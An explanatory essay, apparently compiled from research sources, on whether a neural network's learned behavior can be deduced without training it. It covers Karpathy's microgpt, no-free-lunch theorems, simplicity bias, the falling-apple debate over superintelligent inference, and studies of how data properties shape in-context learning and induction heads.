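# Dependence of neural network behavior on the statistics of natural data as a limit on deduction

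## What would it take to deduce what a neural network learns?

A neural network is a computer program that contains many adjustable numbers, called weights. Programmers write the rules by which the weights turn an input into an output, but a training procedure sets the weights, adjusting them repeatedly in small steps until the outputs fit a collection of examples. The trained network's behavior therefore depends on the examples as well as the program, so someone who has read every line of the program may still have little idea how the network will behave.

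One argument is that no researcher, however capable, could deduce a network's behavior by thought alone, because that behavior depends on facts about text, images and other records of the world that somebody has to observe. This question matters for automated AI research, because an AI system that reasons much faster than people would speed up the field most if reasoning could replace training networks. If it cannot, the computing power available for experiments limits the pace of research, and people disagree about how much more could be learned from the same computing power with greater skill.

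### A network small enough to read in full

In *microgpt*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy writes a language model, a network that predicts the next piece of a text, in 200 lines of Python. It is trained on 32,000 names. The pieces, called tokens, are the 26 letters and a marker for the start or end of a name. Given "mar", the network assigns a probability to each of the 27 tokens as the next one. It has 4,192 weights and bases each prediction on at most 16 characters, according to The Daily Compress' *microgpt* (2026), a summary of Karpathy's guide.

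The loss measures prediction error. If the network gave probability *p* to the character that actually came next, the loss on that character is −ln *p*, and the program averages this over the characters of a name. An untrained network gives all 27 tokens nearly equal probability, so the loss starts near ln 27, or about 3.30. At each step the program takes one name, computes the loss, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that would lower it. This procedure is called gradient descent, and the series of steps is a training run. Karpathy's run lasts 1,000 steps, which uses about 3% of the list and lowers the loss to about 2.37. Guessing among 11 equally likely characters would give about the same loss, since *e* to the power 2.37 is 10.7.

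The list of names is a dataset, a finite sample from a data distribution. The distribution gives the probability that the source (here, parents naming children) produces each possible name. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) explains that the aim is a low average error over the whole distribution, but because the distribution is unknown, training lowers the average error over the sample, and researchers then check the result on examples they held back. A data statistic is any number or curve computed from the data, such as the share of names that end in "a".

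Large language models go through the same procedure in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the network learns to predict the next token of a huge body of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset, often to give the model a particular skill or manner. For example, talkie, a model with 13 billion weights, was pretrained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. The talkie-lm page *talkie 13b* also lists a version fine-tuned on instructions and responses extracted from etiquette and letter-writing manuals and encyclopedias of the period.

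### The argument and its disputed premise

Set out in steps, the argument has four premises.

1. What a trained network does depends on its design and on its training data.
2. The relevant facts about natural data, meaning data that arose from people or the physical world, are contingent. They could have been otherwise, and no theorem fixes them.
3. To know a contingent fact, someone has to observe it.
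4. Some of the relevant facts show up only when someone trains a network on the data.

It follows that reasoning cannot replace all experiments.

Hardly anyone disputes that what a network learns depends on its data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says that how well a modern network does on new examples depends on interactions among data, architecture, capacity and training algorithm. *Introducing talkie* gives a concrete case. It compares talkie, a language model trained on old text, with a model that has the same architecture and was trained with the same amount of computation, but on a modern web collection called FineWeb. Talkie did worse on standard tests on average. On tests of knowledge, removing the questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two models performed similarly on core language understanding and numeracy. The talkie team suspects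 that errors in the machine transcription of old print and a different spread of subjects explain part of the remaining gap, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of subject matter. It does show that models with the same design behaved differently when trained on different text.

Part of that result could have been predicted without training a model. Anyone who knew the dataset's cutoff date could have predicted that a model trained on pre-1931 text would fail questions about television serials. The rough tie on numeracy is much harder to predict from that date.

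The second premise needs qualifying, because natural datasets have much in common. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) points to Zipf's law, the power law that word frequencies follow in many languages, and to similar power laws in images and sound. It argues that deep learning must rely on such shared structure, since the no-free-lunch theorems rule out a learner that succeeds on completely arbitrary data. A researcher can assume Zipf's law for a language she has never studied, but she knows the law because somebody counted words. Similarly, much of the reasoning about language models that seems to require no data draws on the English the reasoner has heard and read since infancy. The third premise therefore requires only that somebody has made the observation at some time, not necessarily the researcher who uses it.

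Together, those three premises show only that a researcher must look at data or rely on someone who has, not that she must train anything. The conclusion about experiments therefore depends on the fourth premise, which is the one in dispute.

The best support for the claim that dependence on natural data limits deduction is a gap in present theory. The loss of large models falls as a power of the amount of data, the size of the model and the computation used. Researchers measure these powers, called scaling exponents, from training runs. According to Simon and colleagues, no framework can yet reliably predict the exponents from properties of the dataset and the architecture across realistic settings. But this describes the current state of the theory, so it is weak evidence about what any researcher could deduce. Simon and colleagues also list predicting these exponents among the problems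 they expect a theory to solve within a decade.

### What the researcher starts with

How much a researcher can deduce about what a neural network learns depends on the information she has. Suppose she has only the design, meaning Karpathy's 200 lines and the set of 27 tokens, without the file of names. (The program collects its letters from the file, so somebody has to tell her the alphabet.) She can deduce that the output will be 27 probabilities that add up to one, that the loss will start near 3.30, and that no character more than 16 places back can affect a prediction. All of this would stay true if somebody swapped the names for a list of Italian surnames spelled with the same 26 letters. Whatever follows from the design alone has to hold for every dataset the program could take, so it cannot include anything that differs between a network trained on one list and a network trained on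 another. She therefore cannot deduce which letter the trained network will favor after "mar".

Now give her some measurements. A table of how often each character follows each other character has 27 × 27 = 729 entries, and from it she can compute

*H* = −Σ *p*(*a*, *b*) ln *p*(*b* | *a*),

where *p*(*a*, *b*) is the share of adjacent pairs in the list that consist of *a* and then *b*, and *p*(*b* | *a*) is the share of *a*'s that have *b* next. No predictor that looks only at the preceding character can have an average loss on the list below *H*. That is a real deduction about learning from a cheap summary of the data, with no training run behind it. It leaves open how far a network that looks back over 16 characters will get below *H*, or whether 1,000 steps are enough to reach *H* at all. A longer table would help, but there are about 8 × 10²² possible strings of 16 tokens, and a table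 of that size is no summary.

Deducing what a network learns depends on knowing which statistics of the data matter. Simon and colleagues observe that in many cases networks appear to learn from a small set of statistics, but they leave open which ones, and whether the set differs between models or changes during training. If the set is small and someone can identify it, we could deduce much of what a network learns by measuring those statistics.

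Finally, she gets the full dataset, so in one sense she now has everything. Training involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples, but a program draws them from a seed, a number that fixes the whole sequence. *microgpt* sets its seed to 42, so, as *How a GPT Works Line by Line* explains, every run makes the same choices in the same order and arrives at the same result. On large clusters of processors, rounding can differ slightly between runs. Otherwise, the code, the dataset and the seed completely determine the final weights. Even without the seed, she could work out the range of results that different seeds would give.

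The obstacle for her is the amount of arithmetic. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token. If a name is seven tokens long, Karpathy's training run takes roughly 180 million operations, or more than five years of work with pencil and paper at one operation a second. The same rule gives about 2 × 10²² operations for talkie. Simon and colleagues likewise argue that the obstacle in deep learning generally is complexity rather than hidden information, since every weight, gradient and training example can be inspected.

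A researcher who did the calculation by hand would be carrying out the training run, slowly. The data and the design already contain the information that determines the answer, so "only by training" in the fourth premise has to mean that no method of finding the answer takes much less computation than the run itself.

Whether we can deduce what a network learns with less computation than training it takes is partly a question for the theory of computation. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011) defines predicting a computation as getting its result faster than the machine that performs it. By that definition, even a deterministic process is unpredictable if the machine is already using the fastest possible method. Nobody has shown that gradient descent is the fastest way to find the weights it finds, but *Universality of Gradient Descent Neural Network Training* (2020)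 offers some support for the idea. It proves that for any algorithm that chooses a network's weights, one can build an extended network on which gradient descent ends up making the same choice. A shortcut that worked for every network and every starting point would therefore be a shortcut for arbitrary computations, which is too much to expect. But the extended network needs starting values that depend on the algorithm it copies, so the proof doesn't rule out shortcuts for ordinary networks that start from random weights. Theorists already have exact formulas for the course of training in some simplified networks.

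The difficulty also depends on how detailed the answer must be. A forecaster usually wants to know whether a model will be able to add, or how its loss will compare with the previous model's, and seldom needs the values of all 13 billion weights. A rough answer may be easy to deduce even when an exact one is not.

### Does the theory of wide networks take in the data?

Physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without tracking its individual molecules. In July 2026, people on LessWrong, a web forum whose members have long been interested in AI, argued over whether something similar could work for neural networks. The discussion started from a comparison between a matrix of 175 billion numbers and an engine full of 10²³ gas molecules, which was meant to show that a system with a huge number of parts may still follow simple laws.

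One commenter objected that practically all the results about very wide networks, which have a great many neurons in each layer, are more or less independent of the training data. If so, they cannot explain behavior that appears only when a network is trained on meaningful data rather than random garbage. The other party agreed that this was true of most of the older work, but not of mean-field theory, which takes the data distribution as an input.

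The two bodies of theory differ in how they let the width go to infinity. In the older approach, built around the neural tangent kernel, each weight moves so little during training that the network's internal representations stay almost as they were at the random start. The kernel, which describes how training on one input shifts the output on another, then follows from the network's design. Mean-field theory scales the network differently, so that the internal representations do change. In *Mean field sequence*, an introduction for people who study the insides of networks, Dmitry and Lauren compare the neurons to particles in a gas. Each neuron responds to a shared background, and that background is the sum of all the neurons. Writing both facts as equations and requiring them to agree usually determines the statistical distribution of neurons in the trained network. The equations include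 the training task, so a different dataset gives a different solution.

Even in the older work, the design isn't enough to predict a network's error on new examples. The kernel comes from the design, but according to Simon and colleagues, theorists who use it to make these predictions must also include the structure of the input data.

The commenter then raised a narrower objection that is harder to answer. The data distribution may appear in mean-field theory as a parameter, but the theory treats all distributions alike. Perhaps coarse properties such as averages and spreads have an effect, but nothing in the equations distinguishes intelligent text from noise. The theory only turns one distribution into another, so any understanding of the data has to come from outside it. On this view, the theory could still be useful for applying to networks whatever somebody eventually works out about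 text.

A showpiece of mean-field theory concerns modular addition, in which a network receives two numbers and has to give the remainder of their sum after division by a fixed number. Dmitry and Lauren describe work by Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, who derived the distribution of the neurons in a two-layer network trained on this task. Their derivation covers the trigonometric method the network uses to compute the answer and the fraction of the possible examples at which it stops memorizing and starts to generalize. Experiments matched the derivation closely, though the setting was Bayesian learning, a mathematically easier stand-in for gradient descent. The deduction is striking, but anyone can write out the complete table of correct sums without consulting the world, and no such table exists for English. Some complain that the field needs a theory of data more than a theory of deep learning.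 Simon and colleagues reply that it needs both, and they list what a theory able to capture natural data would look like as the second of their ten open problems.

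## Can learning theory say what a network will learn without facts about the world?

Mean-field theory requires a data distribution as an input, and one of the results known as no-free-lunch theorems suggests that every theory of learning must require something similar. David Wolpert proved in 1996 that, averaged over all possible tasks, no method of learning from examples does better than guessing on cases it hasn't seen. If all possible tasks were equally likely, a researcher who knew everything about a network's design would still have no reason to expect it to do better than guessing on new examples.

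### Eight kinds of oatmeal

*The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the theorem with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or odorless, which makes eight kinds. A rule labels each kind as tasty or not tasty, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. A learner is given the labels of six kinds and must guess the other two. If none of the six is tasty, and the other two are the hot, bright bowls, one odorless and one smelly, then four of the 256 rules fit the known labels.

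| Rule that fits the six known labels | Hot, bright, odorless | Hot, bright, smelly | Mistakes if the learner guesses "not tasty" twice | Mistakes if the learner guesses "tasty" twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bowl is tasty | not tasty | not tasty | 0 | 2 |
| Hot, bright bowls are tasty | tasty | tasty | 2 | 0 |
| Only hot, bright, smelly bowls are tasty | not tasty | tasty | 1 | 1 |
| Only hot, bright, odorless bowls are tasty | tasty | not tasty | 1 | 1 |

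Both learners average one mistake in two guesses. Any other learner would too, because whatever label it gives a bowl, that label is right under two of the four rules and wrong under the other two.

Wolpert's theorem generalizes this. Let *A* be any learner, *S* any set of labeled examples that leaves out at least one input, and *f* the target function, meaning the rule that gives the correct labels. If every possible *f* has equal weight, then

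average over all *f* of (error of *A* on the inputs outside *S*) = 1/2.

The theorem also has a version for partly random labels. Error here means mistakes on yes-or-no labels, and the theorem may not hold for other measures of error.

Testing only on inputs outside *S* means that a learner gets no credit for remembering labels. If all eight bowls counted, a learner that remembered six labels and guessed the other two would get seven right, averaged over all 256 rules, while a learner that ignored what it had seen would get four. Most of learning theory does count inputs the learner has already seen.

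The equal weights matter more, because if all 256 rules are equally likely, the label of the seventh bowl is a coin toss whatever the first six were. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, give the example of a sequence of a million 1s. Under equal weights, the next digit is still as likely to be 0 as 1. The average therefore describes a world in which past cases carry no information about new ones, so all learners do equally well there.

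Wolpert knew that some learners do better than others in practice, but his claim was about what anyone can prove without assumptions about the task. He therefore held that cross-validation, the standard practice of testing several learners on held-back data and keeping the best, has no more formal justification than keeping the worst. He said that anyone who objected that real tasks don't have equal weights would have to prove it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that equal weights are also an assumption, and that Wolpert never justified it.

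They keep a weaker theorem that does not use weights. For any learner that takes only data as input, there is some task on which it does badly and another learner does well. Every such learner must therefore have an inductive bias, a built-in preference among the rules that fit its data equally well, and that bias will suit some tasks and not others.

### What a researcher can prove before seeing the data

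Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that the skeptical reading misdescribes many standard methods. These take two inputs, the data and a model, which here means a list of candidate rules that the user has chosen. One such method picks the rule on the list that makes the fewest mistakes on the training examples. If the list has *M* rules and there are *n* examples, the expected error of the chosen rule exceeds that of the best rule on the list by at most

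√(ln *M* / 2*n*).

With a million candidate rules and 10,000 examples, the gap is at most 2.6 percentage points. This holds for any data distribution, as long as the examples are drawn independently from it and the new cases come from it too. By the same mathematics, picking the rule with the most mistakes on the examples would give a rule close to the worst on the list. Picking the rule with the fewest mistakes is therefore provably better, relative to the list, than picking the one with the most, and no-free-lunch theorems don't change that.

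A researcher can work out this guarantee without seeing any data, but she can't use it to predict which rule the method will choose or whether the best rule on the list is any good. The guarantee still holds if the best rule is wrong 49% of the time, but the result is then nearly useless. She needs some experience of the task to believe that the list contains a good rule, and her inference from that experience will have its own assumptions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that this chain of justification has no obvious end. They regard it as the philosophical problem of induction, the question of what justifies expecting unobserved cases to resemble observed ones, and see nothing in it specific to machine learning.

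They also concede that deep learning fits this picture poorly, because it is hard to separate the method from the model. The formula shows part of the difficulty. If a computer stores each of the 4,192 weights in Karpathy's network in 32 bits, there are about 2^134,000 possible settings. If a network of that size were used to sort 32,000 names into two classes, and each setting counted as a separate rule, the formula would give a gap of at most 1.2, or 120 percentage points. The gap can't exceed 100 points anyway, so this guarantees nothing. Counting the rules a network could represent can't explain why it learns one that works.

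### Simplicity as the missing assumption

Goldblum and colleagues propose an assumption that would close most of this gap. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program, in some fixed programming language, that outputs it. A million 1s have low complexity because a one-line program prints them. Most strings have no such program, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. At most a fraction 2^(1−*k*) of all strings of a given length can be shortened by *k* bits or more, so at most one string in 512 can be shortened by ten bits or more. An average over all possible datasets is therefore almost entirely an average over data without patterns.

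Real datasets, by contrast, can be compressed. Goldblum and colleagues used an ordinary compression program to reduce a collection of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes, including the program needed to unpack it. When they shuffled the contents first, the result was 837 megabytes, which means that much of the saving came from the order in the text. A recording of people reading aloud also compressed better in its original order, though by a smaller margin.

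Learning is linked to compression because a good predictor is also a compressor. If a network gives high probability to the correct labels, someone who has the network can write those labels down in fewer bits. Goldblum and colleagues used this to prove their own no-free-lunch theorem. If the labels in a large dataset are coin tosses, no classifier of limited size can fit them much better than chance, because one that did would compress labels that have no shorter description.

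They also argue that neural networks favor simple functions, and that this explains how well networks do on new cases. Their version of the guarantee weights each rule by its simplicity, where the earlier formula counted all rules equally. With probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new cases ≤ error on training cases + √((*K* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*),

where *K* is roughly the length in bits of the shortest description of the trained network. A network with millions of weights can still have a small *K* if it computes something simple.

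To test whether the preference is general, Goldblum and colleagues trained convolutional networks on data that such networks weren't designed for. A convolutional network is built for images and applies the same small filters across a whole picture, which makes sense because neighboring pixels usually belong together. The researchers took tables, on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, and turned each row into a picture in which each pixel stood for one entry, so neighboring pixels were unrelated. The networks still predicted new rows well, and the guarantee above accounted for most of their success. This is good evidence that a bias toward simplicity helps far outside the domain a network was designed for. It is weaker evidence that a network's success can be predicted in advance, because the researchers measured both *K* and the training error after training.

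In another experiment, they had language models with the GPT-2 design and random weights generate sequences of ten tokens, using only two different tokens, and counted how often each sequence appeared. Repetitive sequences came up far more often than they would by chance. GPT-2 models pretrained on text had the same bias more strongly. Some of the bias toward simplicity therefore comes from the design alone, and a researcher could in principle work out that part without seeing any data.

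GPT-3, a larger model, had a similar bias on sequences of numbers from short formulas. For example, the formula (2 + *i*) × *i* gives 0, 3, 8, 15. The probability GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of the formula, and more steeply for better versions of the model. But GPT-3 had been trained on a huge amount of text, so we can't tell from this result how much of the bias came from the model's design and how much came from the data.

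An assumption of simplicity can be stated in a sentence, and testing candidate networks against real data takes relatively few examples. Goldblum and colleagues imagine someone choosing among 100 million networks by their error on 20,000 held-back examples. With more than 99% probability, the chosen network's error on new cases would be within 3.4 percentage points of its error on those examples. The amount of data therefore wouldn't prevent someone from finding a suitable design by trial, but they would have to train 100 million networks, which Goldblum and colleagues call impractical.

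### Where simplicity runs out

The no-free-lunch theorems show that learning needs some assumption about the world, but that assumption could be short, easy to find and already known. If assuming that the world is fairly simple were enough to work out what a network would learn, the dependence on natural data would be real but would matter little to researchers.

The oatmeal example shows the limits of such an assumption. The shortest of the four rules is "no bowl is tasty", so a learner that favors simplicity guesses "not tasty" for both unseen bowls. If the truth is "hot, bright bowls are tasty", which is only slightly longer, both guesses are wrong. Tasting one hot, bright bowl would rule out "no bowl is tasty", which reasoning about simplicity can't do. The ranking also depends on the language in which we write the rules. Changing the language changes every program's length by at most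 a fixed amount, which hardly matters for a dataset of several gigabytes but could easily reorder four short rules.

Many more facts are missing in natural text. If we assumed only a preference for simplicity, we would expect a language to have a few general rules for forming the past tense, but we couldn't deduce that English uses "went" instead of the regular "goed". The compressed Amazon reviews still take up 393 megabytes. The shortest possible description may be much smaller, since ordinary compression programs miss a lot of structure, but nobody would expect it to fit on a page. Highly compressible data contains far less information than its length suggests, but that can still be far more than a person could guess.

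Networks also don't favor exactly the functions that short programs compute. A transformer, the design behind most language models, does a limited amount of computation on each input. Goldblum and colleagues note that this limit prevents it from running many short algorithms that would work well on new cases, and that transformers have failed on simple problems with a recursive structure, where a pattern contains smaller copies of itself. To predict what a transformer will learn, a researcher therefore needs to know what is simple for a transformer. Even then, the simplest pattern in the training examples may be a shortcut, a cue that predicts the labels there but fails elsewhere.

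A general bias seems to largely explain why one design can learn many things. Goldblum and colleagues point to transformers that do well on a wide range of small tables, including one pretrained only on simulated tables. But explaining what a network will learn from a particular body of text requires facts about that text.

### Three frames of a falling apple

The best-known argument that a very capable reasoner would need to observe very few facts about the world comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008). In it, flickering stars transmit a picture of about four million bits to an Earth whose inhabitants are much cleverer than we are. They spend ten years on the first picture and infer that it depicts objects in a space with five dimensions. After a few more pictures, they understand much of the physics of the senders' universe. Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein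 used his observations very inefficiently. He writes that a superintelligence with a webcam would have general relativity as "a hypothesis under direct consideration" by the third frame of a falling apple.

His standard of efficiency is Solomonoff induction, an idealized method that considers every hypothesis a computer program could express. It gives each hypothesis a starting probability that halves with every extra bit in its program, then revises the probabilities as observations come in. One bit of observation can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining probability. A theory that takes 1,000 bits to write down starts with a probability of around 2^−1000, so in the best case about 1,000 bits of evidence could make it a serious candidate. A webcam frame contains far more bits than that. The claim is consistent with this arithmetic, but the arithmetic assumes that the bits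 are informative about the theory.

The computational physicist who writes as titotal argues that they aren't. He accepts that a superintelligence could infer three-dimensional objects from two frames and perhaps acceleration from three. After that, further frames of the same fall add less and less. Gravity between two apples half a meter apart is a few trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder. On video, two falling apples simply drop side by side, which looks like evidence *against* the idea that masses attract each other. To explain the fall by attraction, the observer would have to suppose that there is an object outside the picture some 10²⁵ times as massive as anything in it. An accelerating spaceship, or a floor that pulls on things, would explain the same frames. Physicists separated Newton's theory from Einstein's with observations suited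 to the purpose, such as a tiny discrepancy in the orbit of Mercury and the bending of starlight near the sun. (The pictures of an apple and of grass in titotal's essay turn out to be computer graphics, made by software that used neither theory.)

Readers on LessWrong defended part of Yudkowsky's claim. One suggested that general relativity might be about as simple as Newton's theory for a mind used to curved geometry, so that it would consider both until evidence distinguished them. Against the claim, another pointed out that a hypothesis that predicts the frames has to describe the camera, the planet and the apple as well as the laws of physics, and that those descriptions may take many more bits than the laws.

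Bayes' rule, which says how evidence should change probabilities, settles most of this. For two theories *G* and *N* and observations *D*,

*P*(*G* | *D*) / *P*(*N* | *D*) = [*P*(*G*) / *P*(*N*)] × [*P*(*D* | *G*) / *P*(*D* | *N*)].

If general relativity and Newton's theory predict the same pixels, the last factor is 1 and the frames don't change the odds between them. General relativity could still be on the list of hypotheses, as Yudkowsky says. He also notes that a bit carries no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. Titotal takes the passage to mean that the superintelligence would think relativity fairly likely, and his objections to that claim succeed. They don't address the more general point that people extract only a small part of the information in what they see.

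Somebody predicting a neural network can have the entire training set, which contains vastly more than three frames, so the comparison with the apple understates how much data she has. But the comparison also relies on Solomonoff induction, which requires unlimited computing power, and her main obstacle is a lack of computing power.

### Limits on improving a predictor from within

In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2015) used Bayes' rule to argue that an AI system couldn't become a much better predictor just by rewriting itself. He was replying to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had warned that a system might improve itself at an accelerating rate, causing an intelligence explosion. In Bostrom's model, the rate of improvement equals the effort applied divided by the difficulty of further progress. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and difficulty stays constant, intelligence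 grows exponentially. Benthall pointed out that if difficulty also rises in proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows at a constant rate.

To find out how the difficulty might behave, he listed four things that determine how well a Bayesian reasoner predicts.

- **Accuracy of the calculation.** The system can correct its approximations, but nothing beats a perfectly accurate update.
- **Speed.** It can find faster algorithms until it reaches the limit of its hardware.
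- **The prior,** the probabilities it assigns before seeing any data. Without data it has no grounds for changing these, so any improvement would be luck.
- **Data.** There is no upper limit here, but the system has to interact with the world to get more.

Benthall concluded that a system would mainly need hardware and data from outside itself to improve its predictions, and that people worried about AI should turn to policy on access to data. He acknowledged that the argument wasn't decisive.

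The limits he describes are real, but he does not estimate how far existing systems are from them. Yudkowsky's story, written years earlier, illustrates how high a limit can be with the example of a supernova, whose power is limited but would still overwhelm a flame-retardant suit. The claim about priors also fits an ideal reasoner better than a working one. Engineers often change a network's design after seeing where earlier designs failed, using data they already had to improve its inductive bias. A system could do the same with its stored data, and might keep finding new uses for it for a long time.

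A researcher with the full training set and the code no longer lacks data, one of Benthall's four factors. She is still limited by the accuracy and speed of her calculations, the two factors that Benthall agrees a system can improve on its own.

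## Which abilities appear only when the training data has certain properties?

A researcher with a complete training set can count anything in it, but only if she knows what to look for. The most closely studied ability that depends on properties of the training data is in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in the prompt without any change to its weights. GPT-3 showed this ability in 2020, although its developers had done nothing specific to produce it.

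GPT-3 was a transformer, a design that had recently replaced older ones, so the design was one possible cause of its in-context learning. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) tested whether the training data also mattered. Natural text is "bursty", meaning that a word that is rare overall tends to appear in clusters. Most distinct words are rare, and many change meaning with context. Typical datasets for training image classifiers have none of these properties, because each class appears about equally often, at random, and with a fixed label.

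### Handwritten characters with fixed labels

Chan and colleagues used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 characters from many alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. A training sequence had eight images, each followed by its numeric label, and then a ninth image whose label the network had to predict. Each character kept the same label throughout training.

In a bursty sequence, the ninth image's character also appeared three times among the first eight. A second character appeared three times too, so the network couldn't succeed by repeating the most common label. The network could get the answer either by copying the label from a matching image in the sequence or by storing every character's label in its weights, which the researchers call in-weights learning. In the other sequences the images were random, so there was usually no matching image to copy from.

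Two tests distinguished in-context learning from in-weights learning. The in-context test used characters left out of training. Each sequence had four examples of each of two new characters, which the researchers labeled 0 and 1 at random, so the network could find the right label only in the sequence. Guessing would be right half the time. The in-weights test used familiar characters with their usual labels, but the character in the ninth image, which the network had to label, did not appear in the first eight. Chance accuracy on this test was usually 1 in 1,600.

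The networks learned better in context and did worse from memory when more of the training sequences were bursty. With 90% of sequences bursty, raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 had the same two effects. Rotating and mirroring the images to make 12,800 characters improved in-context learning further. Giving each character several possible labels also helped, as long as its label stayed the same within a sequence. More varied drawings of each character helped too, which surprised the researchers because variety makes the task harder. The variety hindered memorizing more than it hindered learning in context.

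In all these experiments, a network that was good at one kind of learning was poor at the other, whereas large language models do both. Chan and colleagues then made some characters more common than others. They gave the character of rank *x* a probability proportional to

1/*x*^α,

so that α = 0 makes all characters equally common and a larger α makes the distribution more uneven. With 12,800 characters and α = 1, the ten most common account for about 29% of all appearances. With α = 3, the top three account for 97%. The networks trained with α = 0 learned in context but memorized almost nothing, and strongly uneven data had the reverse effect. At α = 1, a network did well at both, although it memorized only the most common characters. The rare ones stayed at chance for every value of α. The exponent in Zipf's law for natural languages is also about 1, but Chan and colleagues warn that the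 best value may differ under other training conditions.

The researchers also trained two kinds of recurrent network, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a running summary forward. Neither kind did better than chance at in-context learning under any of the 15 combinations of settings tried for each. Transformers failed too when trained on unsuitable data, so the ability needed both the right design and the right data.

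Chan and colleagues predicted the effects of burstiness and rare classes from what they knew about language, before they trained any models. That counts in favor of deduction, but they already knew from GPT-3 that the ability they were trying to explain existed, and they found the effect of varied drawings only by training models.

### The number of tasks in the training data

Another property is how many different tasks the data contains. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, studied this with a problem for which the best possible answers are known. Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, *w*. The network receives examples of inputs *x* with outputs

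*y* = *w* · *x* + noise,

and has to predict the next output. In training, *w* always came from a fixed set of *M* tasks. The researchers then tested the network on new tasks.

They compared its predictions with two formulas. The memorizing formula uses only the *M* training tasks, weighting each by how well it fits the examples, and is the best possible predictor on those tasks. The other, ridge regression, assumes only that the numbers in *w* come from a bell curve, and is the best possible predictor on new tasks.

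With up to about 64 training tasks, the network behaved like the memorizing formula and did poorly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved toward ridge regression. Training on more examples of the same tasks made the network more like the memorizing formula when the number of tasks was below a threshold, somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768. Above that threshold, more examples made it more like ridge regression, and so better at new tasks.

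This reversal would have been hard to deduce. The memorizing formula has the lower training loss, so a researcher who assumed that training finds the predictor with the lowest loss would have expected the network to memorize for any number of tasks. The threshold roughly doubled each time the list *w* doubled in length. It also depends on more than the data, since it was lower for a smaller network and for training with a stronger penalty on large weights. Someone could use these findings to make a rough forecast for another regression problem, but for text, Raventós and colleagues say it is unclear how to divide a corpus into tasks, let alone count them.

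### An ability that fades with more training

In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) repeated the 2022 Omniglot experiment, but ran most of the training for 50 million steps instead of 500,000. In-context learning peaked and then faded, even as the training loss continued to fall. The networks slowly switched to using labels stored in their weights, although every training sequence was bursty and copying the label from the context would have given the right answer each time.

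More characters made the decline in in-context learning more gradual, and frequencies with α = 1 delayed it. With α = 2, in-context learning never appeared. Penalizing large weights may prevent the decline. A forecaster who knew every result from 2022 could therefore have correctly predicted a network's behavior after 500,000 training steps but mispredicted it after 50 million steps on the same data.

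*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) presents a small mathematical model of this loss, in which the two strategies compete but also help each other develop. Guided by the model, the researchers changed the data to remove the long-run advantage of the stored labels. When they made the final image match one of the images earlier in the sequence, in-context learning lasted.

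Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain both the task threshold and the later fading by a trade-off between simplicity and fit. A rule that memorizes the training tasks is more complex than a general rule because it has to store every task. Early in training, there is too little evidence to justify this complexity, so the model uses the general rule. As training continues, the memorizing rule's small advantage in loss accumulates until it outweighs the added complexity, and the model shifts to memorizing. The time this takes grows faster than the number of tasks.

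Their equation has three adjustable numbers, which they fitted to some of their training runs. It then predicted the outputs of networks trained under other conditions almost perfectly, without using the networks' weights. The prediction relies on the kind of bias toward simplicity that Goldblum and colleagues described, and it also requires a formula for each strategy the network might learn. The researchers could write these formulas for artificial problems such as regression and drawing colored balls from urns, but nobody has them for English.

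### Counting repeated pairs of words

In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) tried to predict the appearance of induction heads in transformers trained on natural text. Attention heads are transformer components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, and an induction head is an attention head that completes repetitions. If "Harry Potter" appeared earlier and the current token is "Harry", the induction head makes "Potter" more likely. Many researchers think induction heads are largely responsible for in-context learning, though others give more credit to a different kind of head.

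Aoyama and colleagues trained models on a billion tokens of English web text. They varied the number of passages the model processes before each update of its weights, *B*, and the number of tokens in a passage, *C*. Induction heads appeared after roughly

574,000 × *B*^0.63 × *C*^0.38

tokens. With 16 passages of 1,024 tokens each, that is about 46 million tokens. The formula's values had a correlation of 0.986 with the observed ones, for models from 50 million to 7 billion weights. Anyone about to train a similar model on similar text can use this to make a good forecast. But the formula has no term for the text itself. Whatever English contributes is hidden in the constant 574,000, which the researchers had to estimate from completed training runs.

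A second experiment concerned the data. The researchers generated artificial text from a table of which tokens follow which on the web, and controlled two statistics. Frequency, *P*(A), is the share of positions at which a token recurs after appearing earlier in the passage. Reliability, *P*(B), is how often the token that followed it the first time then follows it again. After training 60 models, they estimated that induction heads form when reliability is above roughly

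*P*(B) = 0.156 × *P*(A)^−0.378.

The pairs must repeat about 37% of the time if recurring tokens make up 10% of the text, and about 89% of the time if those tokens make up 1%.

Anyone can count both statistics in a new corpus before training, so this is the closest we have to an easy way to predict from data whether the mechanism will form. But the two statistics aren't sufficient. When the underlying process chose each token independently of the one before, induction heads did not form by the main measure, even with very frequent repetition. Near the boundary, the outcome also depended on whether word frequencies followed Zipf's law and whether words fell into categories.

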